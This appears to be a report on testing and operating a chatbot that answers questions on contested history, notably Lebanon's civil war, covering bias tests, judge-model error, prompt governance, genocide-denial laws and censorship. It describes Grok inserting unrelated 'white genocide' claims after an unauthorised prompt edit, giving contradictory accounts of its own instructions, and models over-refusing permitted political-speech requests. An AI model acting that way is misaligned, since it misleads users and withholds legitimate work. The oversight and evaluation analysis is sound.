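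The same study tested whether adding a loaded phrase would change a model's classification of an event. In Nigeria, adding "using excessive force" changed the classification in 19.3% of 114 trials, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. The most striking figure, 66.7% for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, comes from only six trials. Some of these phrases also add information about the event, so a changed classification isn't always an error. The models were small, and the two the researchers had trained on ACLED data were much more stable.

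Another method is to keep the text the same and change which country it is attributed to. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* covers 109 historical events, with two accounts of each from the viewpoints of two countries among the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Four models had to choose which account was correct, or answer that both or neither were. When the accounts had no country labels, GPT-4o-mini chose the American one in 81% of its answers about disputes between the United States and China. With an instruction to be unbiased, the figure was 83%, a difference of one answer in 42.

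When the researchers attached each country's name to the other's account, GPT-4o-mini rejected both accounts in 43% of its answers, up from none. The names clearly affected its answers, but rejecting both may have been sensible because each account now had a false label. A Lebanese version of the test should swap labels only on statements that either party could plausibly have made, such as "Our men fired in self-defence."

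### Translating the prompts and repeating the questions

A bad translation can by itself make an assistant's answers differ between languages, so one fluent speaker should translate each prompt and another should translate it back without seeing the original. They should also compare the tone of the two versions.

The operator can test its system prompt in a similar way. In their project with peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues had a model write statements from English instructions and from instructions and examples translated into Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic. Native speakers compared the statements without knowing which were which, and always preferred the ones from the translated versions.

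Suppose the operator asks 200 questions in both standard Arabic and Lebanese Arabic. The assistant fails 30 of them only in dialect and 10 only in the standard language. On the other 160, it passes in both or fails in both. The gap is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of questions to another, is:

√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² / 200) / 200 = √38 / 200 ≈ 0.031

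Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points, so the true gap is probably between 4 and 16 points. This is good evidence that the assistant performs worse in dialect, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

Showing that there is no important gap takes more questions. If 10% of questions failed only in dialect and 10% only in the standard language, the measured gap would be zero, but with 200 questions its interval would still be ±6 points. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 310 questions, and ±3 points about 850. A finding of no significant difference can therefore mean only that the test was too small.

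The operator should also ask each question several times, since a model may answer correctly only on some attempts. Asking 200 questions five times each gives a better estimate for each question, but treating the 1,000 answers as separate questions could make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Abboud and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by resampling whole scenarios when they calculated their intervals, because prompts built from one scenario are not independent.

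Even if the assistant states an essential fact correctly in all 60 attempts, for example that the Phalangists fired on the bus, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### Scoring the answers and checking the judge

People can't read thousands of answers quickly, so operators will probably use a language model to judge most of them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers in a major research archive that mentioned this method, but only 33 that used it to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of those 33 relied on a single judge. According to the survey, judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, where they are most tempting to use because human experts are scarce.

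A judge model can do well on an easy task and still miss a slanted account of history. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judge models usually agreed with people more than 85% of the time, including in Arabic, but did worse in Igbo. They only had to decide whether an answer had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it, which is easier than noticing that an answer about Lebanese history doesn't say who carried out an attack.

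Suppose the assistant fails 20% of the time in both standard Arabic and dialect. The judge never marks a good answer as a failure, but it catches 90% of failures in standard Arabic and only 60% in dialect. The measured failure rate would then be 18% in standard Arabic (0.9 × 20%) and 12% in dialect (0.6 × 20%), so the assistant would wrongly appear 6 percentage points better in dialect. Asking more questions would not correct this error, but it would make the operator more confident in the wrong result.

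Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this kind of error with a formula from 1978. Applied to failures, it is:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge never flags good answers, the formula gives 20% in both cases (0.18 / 0.9 and 0.12 / 0.6). If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of good answers, the measured rates would be 22% and 16%, and the formula would still give 20% for both.

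To estimate these rates, the operator needs people to label a sample of answers in each language. If they identify 50 failures in dialect and the judge catches 30, its catch rate could be between about 46% and 74%. The reported 12% failure rate would then mean a true rate between 16% and 26%, and the limited number of test questions adds further uncertainty. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled answers to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

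The method also assumes that people agree on which answers are correct or have a rule for settling disagreements. Reviewers in a divided society may not agree, so the operator should calculate separately how many of the faults found by each community's reviewers the judge also catches. If the judge catches most of the faults that Christian reviewers find but few of those that Muslim reviewers find, it is not a neutral substitute for either group.

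The checks on Poli-Bias are a useful example. Two students scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the scores from Claude, the judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement was 0.75 with each other and 0.50 with Claude. Half of the pairs were those on which Claude and a second judge had disagreed most. On the other half, which were chosen at random, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. But two students cannot represent both sides of 16 international disputes, so their agreement doesn't show that people in those countries would consider the scores fair.

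Abboud and colleagues also hid the countries' names from the judge. This hardly changed the total scores, but it sometimes changed which country seemed to benefit. Claude judged that Israel came out better in 78% of the relevant pairs with the names visible, and in 50% with them hidden. The judge may have been biased about the countries, or the names may have given it relevant information. An operator can use a judge model to find unequal answers, but people should decide which country those answers favour.

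### What counts as passing

Experts can check whether an answer includes the established findings, but they may not notice that a phrase sounds contemptuous to someone from another village. Paired prompts make equal treatment easier to measure, but an assistant that treats every community equally can still be wrong about all of them. Approval from all communities shows whether people might trust the assistant, but people can approve of a false answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate complete neutrality, so the operator has to say which standard takes priority.

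Stray and colleagues tested the approval standard with 7,434 Americans. Each participant gave their position on four issues and rated one AI answer per issue. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, answers that argued for one side averaged about 0.75 from people who held that position and less than 0.5 from their opponents. A balanced answer, with a short paragraph for each side, averaged 0.68 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals.

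This also bears on whether companies have an incentive to compete by agreeing with users, since users' approval fell by less than 0.1 on average when they got balanced answers instead of ones that agreed with them. But conservatives' approval fell by 0.26 on abortion, and a dispute over who massacred whom may be more like abortion than school vouchers. The participants also only rated the answers and didn't choose between rival assistants.

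The study deliberately used questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than facts. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading claims from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this to future research. This process seems less likely to work for a finding that many people in one community reject, such as the finding that genocide was committed at Srebrenica.

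The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' project offers a better method for involving several groups. Konya and colleagues held separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, for Palestinian citizens of Israel and for people from the West Bank and Gaza, and then a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. A language model combined the most broadly supported statements, and people from each side reviewed the wording before a final vote. One of the main measures was agreement in the least favourable group, so a large group could not outvote a small one. If four Lebanese communities approved of an answer by 85%, 80%, 75% and 40%, the average would be 70%, but this measure would be 40%.

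The dialogues also produced a distinction between justification and explanation that would help Lebanese reviewers. Israeli participants regarded any justification of the 7 October 2023 attack as unacceptable, and some people worried that this would rule out discussing its causes. They agreed to define a justification as a claim that the attack was morally right, and an explanation as an analysis of why it happened. A reviewer could likewise reject a sentence that excuses the Phalangist gunmen but accept one that reports that they said they feared an attack.

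The main objection to seeking shared approval is that it can reward vagueness. Konya and colleagues warn that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones. In their final vote, a general statement that both peoples have a right to self-determination won at least 96% in every group, while a demand to end the occupation and settlement expansion won 84% in the least favourable group. But a concrete demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages still won at least 92%, so agreement didn't require vagueness.

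An operator can limit this risk by considering accuracy and equal treatment before approval. It should set thresholds for all three before the test. The thresholds below are examples, and a service for schools might need stricter ones.

| Standard | Possible threshold | If the assistant misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No failures on an essential finding in 60 attempts per language | Fix it before release |
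| Equal treatment | The whole 95% interval for a gap lies within 5 points of zero | Fix the cause, or ask more questions if the interval is too wide |
| Approval | At least 60% in every community | Revise the wording, order or context, but keep the findings |

Reviewers should mark the exact sentence they object to and explain why, because the operator can't tell what to change from a low rating alone. If Christian reviewers dislike an answer because it names the Phalangists but omits the shooting at the church, the operator should add the shooting.

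## Running the service under pressure from operators, governments and events

An assistant can pass every test in April and give a different answer in May, even if nobody has retrained the model. Staff may edit the system prompt, a government may order the company to remove something, or a court may settle a question that the fact sheet still lists as open.

### One edit to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions that users of the social network X ask in public posts. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to the false claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of an organised extermination campaign. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's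 statistics.

The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised extra checks on employees and, according to SpaceDaily, said it would publish its system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, so outsiders have only xAI's account of the cause.

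In one reply, Grok wrote that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, but in a later reply quoted by eWeek, it wrote that they had not. A model can generate a plausible reason for its behaviour without access to any record of who changed its prompt, so an operator should look for the cause in its own logs.

The promised reforms didn't prevent another failure. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a recently added directive from its prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Publishing a prompt helps outsiders find a bad instruction, but only after the prompt is in use. Review doesn't help if the reviewers approve an instruction without testing what it does.

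People noticed the South African incident quickly because the answers were public and had nothing to do with the questions. If someone changed "Phalangist gunmen" to "gunmen" in a Lebanese assistant's fact sheet, it would affect only people who asked about the bus. Each would privately receive a fluent, relevant answer, so the operator would have to look for that kind of change.

### Who may change an answer

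The stricter approvals should apply to changes that affect who did what. One possible arrangement is:

| Change | Who approves it | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or layout | One editor other than the author | Essential findings in every language |
| The name of a group, place or event | An editor and a fluent speaker of the dialect | Paired prompts for the groups concerned |
| A death toll, or who was responsible | Two editors and a historian who has read the evidence | All the release tests for that event |
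| Return to the last approved version | Any editor on duty | None, but the other editors review it the next day |

Software should enforce these rules by refusing to publish a version without the required approvals, even if the company's owner wrote it. The same rules should cover the fact sheet, the glossary and the list of search sources, since changing any of them can alter an answer as much as changing the prompt. If another company supplies the model, the operator should repeat its release tests before moving to a new version of the model.

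Each log entry needs the old and new text, the time, the author, the approvers, the reason and the evidence. It should also record who asked for the change, particularly if it was a political party, an advertiser or a ministry. Editors should be able to add entries but not delete or rewrite them.

To catch changes that get past these controls, the operator can ask the live service a few fixed questions every hour, in each language and script. If an edit makes the assistant leave out the Phalangists in one answer in five, asking a relevant question five times has about a 67% chance of revealing the omission (1 − 0.8⁵), and asking it 20 times has about a 99% chance.

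### Laws on denying genocide

Bosnia and Herzegovina's ban came from Valentin Inzko, the international envoy who oversaw the peace agreement and could impose laws. His office, the OHR, published it in *HR's Decision on Enacting the Law on Amendment to the Criminal Code* (2021). The ban applies to anyone who "publicly condones, denies, grossly trivializes or tries to justify" genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, but only if a court on a short list, which includes the ICTY and Bosnia's own courts, has established the crime in a final judgment and the person acted in a way likely to incite violence or hatred. The basic penalty is six months to five years in prison.

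Vojin Pavlović, the head of a Serb nationalist association, was the first person in Bosnia to receive a final conviction for denying the Srebrenica genocide. In March 2023 he put up a birthday banner for Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander convicted of genocide, in a town near Srebrenica. That summer he organised a rally for 11 July, when families bury newly identified victims, with posters calling it the day of Srebrenica's "liberation". The Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *Trial Judgment sent out in Vojin Pavlović case* (2025) says this frightened Bosniaks who had returned to the area. The court sentenced him to two and a half years, and its appeals chamber added a year, according to *First definitive conviction in Bosnia for Srebrenica genocide denial*.

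An assistant that states the finding of genocide and adds that many Bosnian Serbs reject it is reporting denial without endorsing it. The Bosnian law therefore seems to allow this answer, which an assistant should give anyway. Requests for a poster like Pavlović's are different, and the operator should get legal advice on them before launch.

Rwanda's *Law on the Crime of Genocide Ideology and Related Crimes* (2018) is much broader. The law makes it a crime to "state or indicate that the genocide was not planned", to say that there was a double genocide, or to deliberately give wrong statistics about the victims. Its definition of "public" includes "a message sent to a person", so it could cover a private chat. Individuals face five to seven years in prison. A court can fine a company up to one million Rwandan francs (less than $1,000) and can also ban it from operating in the country.

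These rules affect accurate answers. A nervous company might remove the fact that the UN tribunal did not convict Théoneste Bagosora of conspiracy, even though stating it should be defensible because the law requires intent. The law also doesn't specify which death toll is correct. Rwanda's government counts more than a million victims, while many foreign estimates are between 500,000 and 800,000, so even a carefully sourced range carries some risk.

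Rwandan courts sentenced the newspaper journalist Agnès Uwimana to ten years under an earlier law for minimising the genocide in an article. The Supreme Court quashed that conviction in April 2012 because the law did not define the offence clearly. Parliament has since rewritten the rules, and the 2018 text is more specific but still leaves a lot to the judge.

### Do these laws protect victims or governments?

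Denial continues to hurt survivors. Munira Subašić, who leads an association of Srebrenica mothers, told Detektor that Bosnia's ban on genocide denial would stop people insulting the mothers and would protect existing judgments (*Bosnian Genocide Denial Ban Pleases Survivors, Angers Serbs*, 2021). Inzko argued that denial was a barrier to peace and noted that the Bosnian parliament had blocked every earlier attempt to outlaw it. Rwanda has another reason for caution, since broadcasters there helped recruit killers in 1994.

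Critics of the Bosnian ban include the lawyer Michael Karnavas, who objects on free-speech grounds and because a foreign envoy imposed it. Bosnian Serb politicians responded to the ban by boycotting the state parliament. It is unclear how much the ban has reduced genocide denial. Federalna's *Akademska zajednica traži strože kazne za negatore genocida* (2026) reports two verdicts and dozens of rejected complaints in five years. After the second case ended in June 2026, a Bosniak vice-president of the Serb-run entity complained in Husnić and Fejzović's *Duraković za Hayat nakon presude Maliću* (2026) that the most senior politicians who deny the genocide still go unpunished.

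The objection that such laws protect an official narrative is stronger in Rwanda, where the government treats almost any mention of atrocities against Hutus as denial. Rwanda Today's *Why laws on genocide ideology were separated and amended* quotes Amnesty International's criticism that the earlier rules were so ambiguous that most people stayed silent. Bosnia's ban is easier to defend because it protects findings that independent courts reached after hearing both sides, and it punishes denial only when it is likely to incite violence or hatred. Even so, an assistant should call Srebrenica a genocide because of the evidence. If it relied only on the law, it would have to change its answer whenever a parliament changed the law.

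### When a government restricts a chatbot

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, modern Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the order affected about 50 posts and that people in Turkey could still use Grok. Some of the posts were vulgar abuse, so blocking them was little loss to most people.

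In September 2025 a court went further and ordered a block on Grok's X account, citing national security and public order. X had not enforced the order when Bianet published *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. Another court used the same grounds to block Grok's output along with 177 news reports and social media posts about alleged stock market manipulation involving a deputy minister. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court* adds that the order covered posts by an opposition member of parliament. Evidently, a government can also use powers it first applied to insults to shield an official from scrutiny.

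Governments can put pressure on a company without a court order. Missouri's attorney general wrote to the companies behind four chatbots after some of the chatbots gave answers he disliked when asked to rank the last five US presidents on antisemitism. In the letters, which his office announced, he demanded information about whether the companies had trained the chatbots to distort facts, and suggested that they might have broken state law. A company could respond to such a letter by quietly changing its chatbot's answers.

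One country's speech restrictions can also affect users in other countries. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The models refused 34% of requests about places where the law restricts such criticism and 14% of requests about places where it doesn't, although all the requests came from Australia. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it refused to write a protest flyer. The study couldn't identify the cause, which might be training data or company rules. It also didn't test history questions, but an operator could easily do so by asking about contested events from several countries.

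### Comply, decline or withdraw

A company that receives a government order can refuse it, withdraw the service, or comply within that country and tell users. The choice should depend partly on whether the order would make the assistant leave something out or state something false.

Local compliance can be acceptable when the order requires only an omission. The Oversight Board recommends telling users which country and which restriction affected an answer. A notice in Rwanda might read:

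> This answer leaves out some published estimates of the death toll because of Rwanda's 2018 law on genocide ideology.

The restriction should depend on the user's country rather than the language, so that a Kinyarwanda speaker in Brussels still gets the full answer. The company should also publish the orders it receives, as the Board recommends. If an order forbids even the notice, users cannot tell an incomplete answer from a complete one, and local compliance loses most of its justification.

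Refusing an order makes more sense when the order protects an official from criticism or requires a false statement, such as a claim that a court cleared someone it convicted. The government may then fine the company or block the service. A foreign company can often take that risk, but a newspaper whose staff live in the country may not be able to. Appealing is sometimes a safer way to resist.

An operator should withdraw the service only as a last resort, because people may then turn to a rival assistant that follows government orders more readily. Withdrawal may still be right if staying would require the assistant to lie or would endanger users. Under Rwanda's definition of "public", even a user's own message could become evidence. An operator should therefore delete conversations about sensitive history as soon as it can, and keep its log of prompt changes in a separate system.

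### When to monitor more closely

Events can also make a correct answer out of date. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) reports that this was the first time the court had held a state responsible for committing genocide. An assistant that correctly described the case as undecided on 18 November would have been wrong to say so a day later. The ruling may also affect legal advice elsewhere, since Rwanda's law covers any genocide that an international court recognises, while Bosnia's ban lists specific courts and omits the ICJ.

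The operator had time to prepare. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) gave the date on 3 November and explained that nobody could appeal. Editors could have drafted an entry for each possible result, translated both, and listed every answer that would need to change. The new answer should state the ruling first, then that Myanmar's government called it unfair, as *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports. It should blame the state, not the Burmese people or Buddhists.

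Operators can plan for elections and commemorations on the same calendar. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Anniversaries bring more questions and more risk. Pavlović chose 11 July for his rally, and Umunota's *Be aware of the crime of genocide ideology and related offenses* urges Rwandans to pay particular attention to the law during the yearly commemoration. A Lebanese operator would increase its checks before 13 April and parliamentary elections, when parties have most reason to revive their accounts of the war.

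Violence breaks out without warning and the first reports are often wrong, so the operator needs a procedure it can start within an hour. The assistant should give the time of its latest information, attribute claims about who attacked, and avoid comparing the attack with an old massacre unless the user asks. Editors can relax these limits once independent sources agree. They shouldn't loosen the rules on established history during the crisis, because parties will press hardest for changes then.

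### Reporting and correcting errors

People should be able to report an answer in the language or dialect they used, without giving their name or sect. The form should save the answer and the versions of the prompt and fact sheet behind it, and ask whether the problem is a fact, an omission, a word or a translation. A reviewer can then repeat the question and look for the same fault in other languages.

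Political parties may organise their supporters to send complaints. If five hundred messages repeat the claim that nobody on the bus had a gun, they should count as one, and a single message with a new witness statement deserves more attention than all of them. A sudden increase in complaints is still a useful sign that something has happened, such as a party leader criticising the assistant on television.

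Correcting the fact sheet fixes future answers but does nothing for people who have already read the wrong one. A newspaper can print a correction for all its readers, whereas an assistant's operator has to find out which users received the error. It can do this without profiling anyone if each saved conversation carries the number of the fact sheet version. Suppose a faulty version left out the Phalangists for six hours. The next time an affected user opened that conversation, they could see:

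> Correction: the answer above did not identify the gunmen who fired on the bus in Ain el-Rummaneh as Phalangists. An editing mistake on 12 April caused the omission, and we corrected it the same day.

The original answer should stay visible beside the correction so that the user can see what changed. Some users will have deleted the conversation or shared a screenshot, so the operator also needs a public page of dated corrections. A spelling mistake doesn't need a notice, but naming the wrong attacker or giving the wrong verdict or death toll does, whichever community the mistake favoured.

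### Who sits on the review panel

The company's own staff may lack the knowledge and independence to decide disputed cases. One model for deciding them is the Oversight Board, which has 20 members from varied political, cultural and professional backgrounds. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, and Meta must respond to its policy recommendations. By Meta's own account, it had responded to 326 of them by December 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*), though a response doesn't necessarily mean that Meta changed anything.

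A Lebanese panel could be smaller, perhaps nine people. It would need historians who disagree about the war, fluent speakers of several regional Lebanese dialects, a lawyer, someone who has worked with families of the missing, and a few ordinary users. Members from the same community should differ in politics, region and age. Giving each sect one seat would encourage members to act as delegates for their sects.

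To keep parties from taking over the panel, the operator can exclude current party officials, candidates and employees, and require members to declare past party work. It can choose the ordinary users by lot from people who apply, and limit everyone to a fixed term. Parties should still be able to submit evidence, and the panel should record it under the party's name. For example, it should write "A Kataeb member of parliament objects" rather than "Christians object", which would treat the party as speaking for Christians who may have voted against it.

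No community should have a veto, because a veto can easily stop any action, as the blocked bills in Bosnia showed. If every Christian member disliked the sentence about Phalangist gunmen but had no evidence against it, the sentence should stay, and the panel should publish those members' objection. A complaint about tone is different, because how readers from the complaining community hear a phrase is itself the evidence.

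The panel should publish its decisions, reasons and dissents, but probably not how each member voted. If votes were public, rivals from a member's own community could attack that member's compromises and promise a harder line. Secret votes reduce that pressure but make it harder to hold members to account, so the company should publish members' names and declared interests.
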